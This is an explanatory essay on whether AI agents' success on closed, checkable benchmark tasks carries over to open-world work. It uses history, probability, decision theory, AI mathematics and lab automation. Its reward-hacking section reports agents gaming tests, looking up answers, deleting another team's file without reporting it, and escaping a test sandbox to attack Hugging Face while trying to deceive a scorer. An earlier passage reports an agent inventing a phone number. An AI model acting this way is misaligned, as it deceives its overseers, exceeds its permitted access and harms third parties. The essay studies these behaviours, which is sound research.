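# Does AI success on closed, well-specified tasks carry over to open-world agent work?

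## Closed tasks, open-world work and the inference between them

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, seeing the result of each action before it takes the next. It acts through tools such as a web browser, a code editor, a payment system or a laboratory robot. The software around the model, called the scaffold, turns the model's output into actions, keeps a memory of earlier steps and supplies the model's instructions. Researchers compare agents mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scoring usually relies on a checker, which is a procedure that determines whether a proposed result is correct, such as a suite of software tests, a proof-checking program or a physical measurement.

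Most benchmark tasks are closed. Their designers fix the goal, the permitted actions and the test of success in advance, and the environment does not change unexpectedly or work against the agent. Much paid work is open-world work. It takes place in live settings where goals are partly unstated, nobody has listed the options, conditions change and other people respond. Agents do very well on many closed tasks, and people may infer from their scores how well they would do open-world work. It matters whether that inference is sound. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rest on such scores.

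### Six properties of a closed task

The word "closed" bundles together six properties that can come apart.

1. Stated goal: somebody has written down, before work starts, everything that counts as success.
2. Listed actions: the rules say what the system may do at each point.
3. Automatic check: a checker can decide whether the result is correct without anyone's judgement.
4. Stable surroundings: nothing changes except through the system's own actions (and, in a game, the other player's moves).
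5. No opponent: nobody is working against the system.
6. Freedom to retry: a failed attempt costs little and leaves no damage behind.

A task can have one of these properties without having a related one. A translator who must keep all of a poem's irony has a clear goal, but no program can confirm that the translation meets it. A farmer deals with weather that changes but isn't an opponent, while a poker player faces opponents but little other change.

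The table below shows which of the six properties each of five tasks has: playing a game of chess; proving a given mathematical statement in a form that software can check; running a chemical screen, in which a laboratory tests a collection of compounds for one measurable effect; doing an office errand, such as arranging a meeting and collecting the figures for it; and running a small shop.

| Task | Stated goal | Listed actions | Automatic check | Stable surroundings | No opponent | Freedom to retry |
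|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though the opponent keeps to the rules | Partly: new games are cheap, moves are final |
| Proof | Yes | Yes, though the possible sequences of steps are endless | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the price of computing time |
| Chemical screen | Mostly: the measured effect stands in for a later use | Mostly | Yes, within measurement error | Mostly: samples decay and instruments drift | Yes | Partly: each run uses up material |
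| Office errand | Partly: the person asking leaves preferences unsaid | No | Seldom | Partly: calendars and plans change | Mostly: colleagues have aims of their own | Partly: nobody can unsend an email |
| Shop | Partly: profit matters, and so do honesty and reputation | No | Partly: the accounts show profit, late | No | No: rivals compete and customers haggle | Little: lost money and lost customers may not return |

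Only the proof comes close to a yes in every column. Even chess, the standard example of a closed task, has an opponent, and some of the shop work is closed, such as adding up the day's takings. The shop is a real case in which Anthropic, an AI company, and Andon Labs gave Anthropic's model Claude a small office shop to manage, with real customers, stock and money.

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, treated how well structured a problem is as a matter of degree. He called a problem well structured "to the extent that" it meets a list of conditions, the first being a definite test that a machine could apply to proposed solutions. Whether a problem meets the conditions also depends on the power of the solver. Designing a house is near the ill-structured end. Reed, who later worked with Simon, explains that the architect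 starts with no specific test of a good design and no clear limit on the structures to consider.

Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* describes the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems as "vague, fluid" and finds no reason to think that AI would need unknown concepts or techniques to solve the ill-structured ones. On his account, a problem looks ill structured when the solver handles one thing at a time while drawing on a very large memory and on feedback about the effects of its actions in the world. If he is right, open-world work differs from closed tasks mainly in how much a system must retrieve and keep track of, and success on closed tasks would be more likely to carry over than if the two were sharply divided.

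### The inference and its two gaps

When people argue that a system is ready for some job, the argument often has this form:

1. The system succeeds on tasks A, B and C.
2. Job W consists of A, B and C.
3. So the system can do W.

This inference has two gaps. First, a system that can do A, B and C separately may not be able to combine them. It may lose something between one and the next, or do A in a way that spoils C. Second, W may contain parts that nobody listed, in which case the second premise is false. The composition problem is whether success on separate or bounded tasks justifies a claim about the larger job they make up.

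Both gaps appeared in an experiment where the conclusion was nevertheless true. Kapoor and colleagues told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks test coding, but this job also required signing the app, releasing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and getting the app through review. The agent published the app with one avoidable intervention by a person, after it lost track of where certain credentials were. Separate tests of coding and form-filling could easily have missed that failure because it occurred between the parts of the job. The agent also made up a phone number for the review process. A list of app-development skills would probably not include knowing what to do when a form requires a fact one doesn't have.

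The run cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25 of that, and almost all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A single run like this shows that the task is feasible but gives little evidence of how often an agent would succeed at it, as the experimenters acknowledge.

A poor result on A, B and C is also weak evidence that an agent can't do W. An agent that could do the job may score badly on the closed version because it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out), exceeds a request limit or exhausts a small test budget.

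The argument also assumes that A is the same thing in the test as in the job. This depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark's name can hide a mismatch between the two. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, observed that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. When programs outscored people on a "question answering" dataset, headlines announced that AI had surpassed humans at answering questions.

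People commit a related mistake, the fallacy of composition, when they conclude that a whole has some property just because each of its parts has it. A wall of light bricks isn't necessarily light, though a wall of red bricks is red. Whether the inference works depends on the property and on how the parts fit together. If a job is to convert 200 invoices from one file format to another and check each one, then succeeding on every invoice is succeeding at the job. But a wedding can go wrong even if the caterer, the band and the florist are all excellent. So pointing out that an argument moves from parts to whole does not refute it, because whether the argument holds depends on the job.

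In a 2025 dispute, Marcus accused the blogger Scott Alexander of a textbook fallacy of composition in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. Alexander had won a bet that image generators would soon manage a certain set of prompts, and he took the win to mean that AI had mastered composing pictures from described parts. Marcus tried new prompts on GPT-4o, the model in question, and it drew a bear with two heads instead of three. The drawings are evidence about a 2025 model but little evidence about later ones. Marcus's logical objection does not depend on them, but it concerns the step from some examples of a kind of task to every task of that kind, which is slightly different from the step from the parts of a job to the whole job.

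### SHRDLU, micro-worlds and the first-step fallacy

AI researchers ran into the composition problem more than fifty years ago, with programs they wrote by hand. The best known is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970. It conversed in typed English about a simulated scene of toy blocks. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) explains that the program had a detailed model of what a simple robot with one hand and one eye would need to know. It carried out commands, answered questions about the scene, discussed its past actions and asked for clarification when it could not understand a sentence. About 50 words were enough to describe everything in its world, and nothing moved unless the program moved it.

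Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, wanted to build many such domains. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), a funding application to the US defence research agency, used the term "micro-world" for a schematic model of some piece of reality. They called it a "fairyland" in which almost every statement would be false of the real thing. They had a respectable reason for wanting such models, since engineers use them. An engineer may first treat a machine as perfectly rigid and frictionless, and get the absurd result that it resists disturbance infinitely at one frequency. She takes this as a sign that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency, and builds a second model, with damping, to study it.

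In the proposal, Minsky and Papert also acknowledged the limits of the programs of the day, which did well by human standards on puzzles and games but hardly matched a small child on problems that called for some grasp of space, time or what people want. In one example, from a children's story, Janet tells Bill that his ball is not very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program has to know about bargaining to understand her. Otherwise it may wrongly conclude that the ball is bad, or merely record that Janet thinks so. Minsky and Papert granted that the list of such requirements looks endless at first, but they bet that it was only large, and that fewer than a million statements would orient a machine to the real world.

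The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that no list of separate abilities would add up to intelligence. "Intelligence is not a piecemeal affair," he wrote in a letter to the New York Review of Books. A program might be clever about blocks, he argued, but without any concept of giving or wanting it would not be intelligent at all. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, an engineer, in 1988, argued more fully that the worlds of business and the theatre are local elaborations of one everyday world that people already share. Each presupposes that common background, so nobody can assemble the background by adding up separate domains. This is the most severe form of the composition problem, because the parts depend on the whole.

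The micro-worlds failed to combine into a larger whole for several reasons. Writing knowledge in by hand was slow and gave brittle results, and IT History Society's *Terry Allen Winograd* treats SHRDLU as a classic example of both problems. The expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules taken from human specialists, often broke down in new situations. According to Mitchell, the specialists had relied on common sense that the rules left out, which is another example of the gap left by unlisted parts. Programs were also hard to scale up. James Lighthill, who reviewed the field for the British government in the early 1970s, blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine a program's facts grows far faster than the number of facts.

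SHRDLU was also less capable within its own blocks world than its fame suggested. In the *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd, who wrote the program, recalled working through its famous dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably answer a question close to one in the dialogue, but nobody tried to make it usable by a stranger who wanted to move blocks.

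Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts what Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and pioneer of machine translation, called the fallacy of the first step. When a machine does something badly that no machine could do before, people assume that with patience it will come to do it well. Bar-Hillel replied that the step from being unable to do something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the step from doing it badly to doing it well. At a conference in 1967, he planned to illustrate this with chess, arguing that six or seven good opening moves do not show that a program can play the rest of the game. The day before his talk, Papert announced that a colleague's program already played like a talented player with at least two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel conceded in public. He later played against the program at MIT, where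 it made textbook moves within a second or so each. On the tenth move he deliberately played something experts would not recommend, and the program computed for a minute and a half, then blundered badly.

Dreyfus broadened the phrase. In his version, the mistake is to assume that every improvement to any program is progress towards general intelligence. Mitchell lists this first among four fallacies of AI research and repeats Stuart Dreyfus's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. François Chollet made the same criticism of chess research in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A person with general abilities can apply them to chess, but the researchers who built chess programs found "no clear path from the specific to the general". A person can commit the first-step fallacy, which is about where a line of research will lead, without making the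 composition error, which is about what one existing system can do, and vice versa.

The warning has a mixed record as a prediction. Bar-Hillel was right about the program he played, but computers later became better at chess than any human. He also doubted that they could converse intelligently, which they now do. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps included IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's chess skill didn't lead to broader abilities, but the language models that followed GPT-3 drive today's agents.

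### Systems trained on broad data

The programs that failed in the past relied on programmers to write in every fact. A large language model gets its knowledge from training on an enormous body of text, and it can explain what Janet is up to although nobody wrote it a theory of bargaining. That weakens the historical case, because background knowledge was where micro-worlds were weakest. MIT around 1970 also had separate programs for blocks, analogy puzzles and applied mathematics, and joining them was a research problem in itself. Today a single model may do A, B and C, using the same background knowledge for each.

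Dreyfus and Dreyfus's argument against micro-worlds does not apply straightforwardly to systems that learn from examples. They were criticizing attempts to spell out common sense as facts and rules. They suspected that common sense was a kind of know-how, a matter of responding suitably in a vast number of special cases, and they wrote that the early neural networks, ancestors of the present models, had "never really been refuted".

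Learning from examples also has a weakness. In 2021 Mitchell described it as shortcut learning, in which a network reaches correct answers through statistical associations that hold in its training data but may not hold elsewhere. Systems have improved much since then, but developers now also train agents on tasks that increasingly resemble benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues note that any task precise enough to score automatically is precise enough to optimise for. An agent's high score on A, B and C may therefore come from long practice on very similar tasks, so Bar-Hillel's tenth move is still worth trying.

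## Searching with a checker and acting without one

When a closed task has an automatic check and retrying takes little time or compute, a system can treat the task as a search through possible answers, such as computer programs or sequences of logical steps. A generator proposes candidates, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. The search ends when the checker accepts a candidate or the system reaches its limit on time or compute.

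The generator in most current systems is a language model, which samples each piece of its output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different attempts. Often only the check is deterministic, so the same candidate always gets the same result. Such a system can produce reliable results even if the generator is wrong most of the time. Without the checker, the system is right only as often as the generator is.

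### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.01 of being correct, then 300 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so a search with a checker succeeds about 95% of the time. The same generator succeeds 1% of the time on a job that allows one irreversible attempt. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p attempts. A generator that is right once in a million times needs about three million attempts, which take 50 minutes if making and checking each attempt takes a millisecond in total.

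The price of a check matters as much as its speed. Checking 300 attempts costs $3 at one cent each and $300,000 at $1,000 each. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where checking requires laboratory tests that are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

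A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt. Someone with 300 candidate answers and no checker who picks one at random is back to a 1% chance. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, separates coverage, which is how often a correct answer turns up among the samples, from precision, which is how often a system can pick it out. Without a checker, systems commonly take the most frequent answer or have a second model score the candidates. The study found that these methods don't always improve with more samples. Voting fails on hard problems because a correct answer that appears in 1% of samples can easily lose to a more common wrong answer.

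The formula also applies to a single task with its own value of p, so using an average over many tasks can give the wrong result. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts across a benchmark. If every task has p = 0.01, then 300 attempts at each will solve about 95% of the tasks. But if half the tasks have p = 0.02 and the agent can't do the other half at all, the average is still 1%, and 300 attempts will solve only about 50%, because more attempts don't help with tasks the agent can't do. For jobs that need every attempt to succeed, the relevant number is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

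### What a faulty checker lets through

So far the checker has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts every correct candidate but also 0.1% of the wrong ones. The rarer correct candidates are, the less a user can trust an accepted result. The table shows the results for a million candidates.

| Correct candidates | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted results that are right |
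|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |

The checker is the same in every row, and only the difficulty of the problem changes. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false alarms even with an accurate test. For 99% of accepted results to be right in the last row, the checker could accept only about one in every million wrong candidates. Wrongly rejecting good candidates does less damage. If the checker rejects half of them, the search needs roughly twice as many attempts.

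Whether a search is worth running then depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and an accepted wrong answer scores −10. If 1 in 100 candidates is correct, an accepted result scores 0.91 − 0.90 = 0.01 on average. If 1 in 10,000 is correct, it scores about −9, and the best number of attempts is zero. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also found that zero attempts was best for almost all the models it examined at that ratio of penalty to reward. It also found that the expected benefit of further samples peaks very early and then declines. Tasks of mixed difficulty would produce that pattern, since an agent solves the easy ones within a few attempts. The tasks still unsolved after a hundred attempts are mostly hard ones, on which the next accepted candidate is likely to be wrong.

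These models are from 2024. A better generator raises p and moves a task up the table, but people also give better generators harder problems, which sit lower in the table.

### Reward hacking

The calculation assumes that the checker accepts wrong candidates only by chance. But an agent can also find and exploit the checker's mistakes through reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring rule without doing what the rule was meant to measure. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

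The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, scoring each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further scores of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1% with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is clear.

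In one scenario, somebody asks an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A checker that measured only free space would have accepted the result.

Even a cheating rate of 0.8% matters in a search, because the pass@k formula also applies to cheating. If each run cheats with probability 0.008, the chance that at least one of 300 runs cheats is about 91%. If an agent also solves a hard problem honestly in 1% of runs, and every cheat gets past the checker, then only about 56% of the accepted results are genuine at a cheating rate of 0.8%, and about 11% at 8%. These figures are illustrative, since Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks and an agent could cheat more or less often on a particular hard problem.

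Agents that work together can also break the assumption that attempts are independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A rejected candidate is harmless in an ordinary search, but agents that share a record can learn from it where the checker is weak.

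An exact check on the result can also miss cheating in how the agent got there. In many cybersecurity tests, an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text, called a flag. The checker only compares strings, so it can accept a flag that the agent found by breaking the rules. NIST, the US standards agency, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three tasks in one such benchmark by using solutions it found online. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bugs that programmers have since fixed, an agent may be able to look up the fix in a newer version of the code. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated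 in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Finding a forbidden shortcut does show some skill, but usually not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

Testers can plant shortcuts in tasks to catch agents that exploit them. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did this in a set of coding and command-line tasks so that a program could detect when an agent took a shortcut. The usual alternatives, human inspection and a second model acting as judge, can both be unreliable. However, this method detects only the use of planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

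Agents may even leave the test environment, in which case the task is no longer closed. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Acting on partial information

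Open-world work seldom offers a set of candidates to try one after another. An agent does something, the world changes, and the agent has to continue from there. The partially observable decision process is a standard mathematical model of part of this situation. At each step, the world is in some state that the agent can't see directly. The agent receives an observation, such as an email or a web page, with clues about the state. It chooses an action, which changes the state with some probability and brings some reward. Because the state is hidden, the agent has to work from a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revise it after every observation.

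Suppose an agent has to invite an important client to a meeting with a manager. The manager's calendar shows a free afternoon, but some people don't write everything down, so the agent puts the chance that she is really free at 80%. A good invitation gains 1 point, an invitation that has to be withdrawn loses 10, and asking the manager first loses 0.2 for the delay and annoyance. Inviting the client at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Asking first, and inviting the client only if the manager is free, has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. The agent should therefore ask, even though it is probably right about the calendar. If withdrawing an invitation lost only 0.5 points, inviting at once would be worth 0.7, which is better than asking first.

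In a search, the agent could have sent the invitation and seen whether it worked. Here it has to decide how much to find out before sending it, and a test that allows retries without penalty barely measures that judgement. An agent trained or tested only where errors have no consequences could be very good at writing invitations and still have poor habits about when to send them.

The model accounts for hidden states and steps that carry a penalty, but its designer must list every available action in advance and supply the reward. In open-world work such as an office job, the agent has no such list. It might suggest a phone call, propose a different manager or point out that a written report would make the meeting unnecessary. Nobody has told it, either, that a withdrawn invitation does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. It has to infer this from the client's importance, the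 manager's temperament and whatever it knows about offices, and it may never learn whether it inferred correctly.

Agents can still do some of this work by search. A coding agent can change a copy of the program, run the tests and discard the copy if they fail. An agent can also draft ten versions of an email and send the best, but to choose it the agent must predict how the recipient will react. That prediction serves as a checker whose rate of false acceptance is unknown. Some research has no checker, not even a slow one. Jobs vary a good deal in how much an agent can rehearse before acting, and this is one of the more useful things to know when deciding whether to give a job to an agent.

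### Savage's small worlds

The calculation about the invitation uses expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory starts from a table with a row for each act, a column for each state of the world and a value in each cell. *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Richard Bradley, gives the example of choosing between taking a bus and walking. The bus is worth −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, and walking is worth −1 either way. If the probability of heavy traffic is one half, the bus has an expected value of −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is better than the −1 for walking. More generally, if the probability of heavy traffic is q, the bus has an expected value of 1 − 3q, so it is the better choice as long as q is below two thirds.

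The calculation can't begin until the table is complete. If the drivers are on strike, the table is missing the column for that state, and if a neighbour would give the traveller a lift, it is missing the row for the best action. Learning from experience doesn't fill these gaps, because the theory revises probabilities by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability of each state by how well that state predicted the new evidence, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This only moves probability between existing columns. It can't raise a state's probability from zero, or assign a probability to a state that nobody thought of.

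Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), restricted it for this reason to what he called small worlds. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, by the economist Ken Binmore, Savage called a world small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. For the theory to apply, Savage wanted decision-makers to imagine every piece of information they might later receive, work out what they would then believe, and adjust their opinions until these were all consistent with one another. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to demand this of people in general, and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too much to plan in full.

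The chess example shows that a closed task isn't always a small world. Chess is closed, but no player can examine all the possible games, so chess programs search a small part of them and estimate the rest. Poker has hidden cards, but its rules list everything that can happen, and programs have beaten leading professionals at it. These games are hard because there is too much to compute. In the bus example the computing is trivial, but the table may be wrong. More computing power makes an AI system better at the first kind of problem, but it isn't obvious that it helps with the second.

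One reply is to add a column labelled "something else". That gives surprises a probability, but the cells in the column are guesses, because nobody can work out what taking the bus would be worth in circumstances that nobody has described. A more practical reply is that people act in large worlds all the time by using a small table and replacing it when it fails. Language models may be good at this, since a model trained on accounts of thousands of strikes can suggest the missing column when someone asks about the bus. It is harder to tell from a benchmark whether an agent will suspect that a column is missing when nobody asks, because the benchmark's designer has already chosen the columns.

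### AI mathematics

Some closed tasks, such as solving open problems in mathematics, are neither easy nor mechanical. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems the model attempted at about 4,000, so it made at least partial progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those attempted. Readers need the number of attempts to tell a model that succeeds on one open problem in eleven from one that succeeds on one in a thousand. The 9% is an average over problems of very different difficulty, so ten more attempts at each wouldn't necessarily solve most of the rest.

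A theorem has too many candidate proofs for blind search. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and each step allows only ten choices, there are 10^1000 sequences to try, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them. Success therefore depends almost entirely on the generator, which must propose steps with a reasonable chance of leading to a proof. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which they take to rule out the swarms of 10,000 agents behind earlier results. An agent can try and drop many ideas in one long run, but a huge number of separate attempts does not explain these results.

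Mathematicians have an exact checker in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify each step of a proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. AI has thus brought automatic checking to areas of mathematics that used to depend on human referees, so the border between closed and open tasks can move.

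Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution. This slip would do no harm, because Lean would accept no proof of a false statement, but a slip that made a hard theorem trivial would be worse. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject can usually compare the formal statement with the intended one easily, although a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions.

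About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The same generator produced the checked and unchecked papers, so the difference between the two groups fits the earlier arithmetic, but three papers are too few to measure it.

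The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 is a cleaner case, because mathematicians had posed the problem in precise terms in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the theorem establishes that no method using only additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a polynomial in the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on the same day, both with versions in Lean. Testing individual methods could not have settled the question, because the theorem rules out infinitely many of them. The systems found an argument that specialists had not found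 in more than four decades.

In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) doubted that anyone could draw wider conclusions from the October release and complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality outside checkable subjects. The figure of 4,000 partly addresses his complaint. His other point stands, because success in mathematics alone can't show how a system performs where there is nothing like Lean. But "no generality whatsoever" is hard to reconcile with results across most broad areas of mathematics, often from one prompt. Whatever makes a good next step more likely in so many fields may also be useful elsewhere.

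The proofs don't test whether an AI can judge which problems are worth solving. An earlier system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply certain four-by-four tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* points out that people chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the candidates and decided that the result mattered. Similarly, VP ≠ VNP was already famous, so everyone knew in advance that a proof would be worth having.

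### Forecasting

Forecasting is closed in a different way from mathematics. A question such as whether a government will fall before June is about the open world, where facts are hidden and people react to one another. But the wording, the deadline and the rule for deciding the answer are fixed in advance, and the forecaster's only action is to give a probability. The check is automatic, or nearly so, and comes weeks or months later.

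The scoring rule matters because a forecaster could otherwise gain by exaggerating. One simple rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 0.9 instead would raise the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, which removes one easy route to reward hacking. However, it takes a long series of questions to distinguish skill from luck, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

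AI systems now do about as well as the best people on such questions. In September 2026 they took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the contest, also compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats as a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points.

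A forecasting bot can't generate 300 answers and keep the one that turns out right, because the outcome isn't known until after the deadline. It can average many attempts to reduce random error, but it has no checker to catch a bias they all share. The Metaculus results are therefore better evidence about judgement under uncertainty than any score that depends on retries. They count against the idea that AI systems fail as soon as the facts are hidden and other people are involved.

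A forecaster still answers questions that somebody else has written. A shopkeeper must first think to ask whether a supplier will go bankrupt and then, on hearing that the chance is 30%, decide whether to order elsewhere. Ordering elsewhere may itself cause the bankruptcy. Forecasting contests mostly avoid this problem because a bot's answer rarely affects the event, but an agent running a shop changes the odds each time it acts on them.

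## Automated laboratory screening

A chemical screen checks each sample with an instrument, but every check takes instrument time and uses up material, and the instrument may respond to something other than what the chemist is looking for. Self-driving laboratories automate such screens. Robots run an experiment, software interprets the measurement, and the result influences which experiment comes next.

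### One cycle, step by step

The A-Lab, run jointly by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and baking them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) describes a 17-day campaign in which people had decided part of every step in advance.

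1. Choosing the targets. People picked compounds that databases of quantum-mechanical calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. They left out anything likely to react with air, because the A-Lab handles its samples in the open.
2. Choosing a recipe. A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target, by analogy with similar known materials, and a second model proposed a temperature. People had limited the range of ingredients and set a short baking time of four hours.
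3. Making the sample. Robots measured out and mixed the powders, moved them in and out of the furnaces and ground up the product. People had designed this sequence, and the software could not decide to regrind a half-finished sample and bake it again.
4. Measuring it. The laboratory used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. People had chosen this as the test.
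5. Interpreting the result. Two models compared the pattern of peaks with calculated patterns and estimated how much of the sample was the target. People had set the threshold: if the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stopped looking for a better recipe.
6. Choosing the next experiment. Below that threshold, an algorithm proposed new ingredients, using calculated energies and the reactions it had already observed. It followed two rules about how solids react, which people had written into it.

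Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish three loops that such a laboratory can close. Operational closure means that the experiment performed was the one intended, so a spilled powder breaks this loop. Epistemic closure means that the result changes a belief or the choice of the next experiment, so a system that repeats a failed recipe breaks this one. Evidential closure means that the record supports the claim based on it, so this loop is still open if the measured pattern fits a familiar compound as well as it fits the target. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a single score which loop to repair, because a badly performed experiment and a badly chosen one both lower it.

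The A-Lab did well on the operational loop. It tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target. It also closed the epistemic loop by learning from failed recipes, though this feedback contributed less than "autonomous" might suggest. Of the 36 targets in the corrected count, 30 came from recipes that the literature-trained models proposed without experimental feedback. The algorithm that learned from failures improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had initially yielded nothing.

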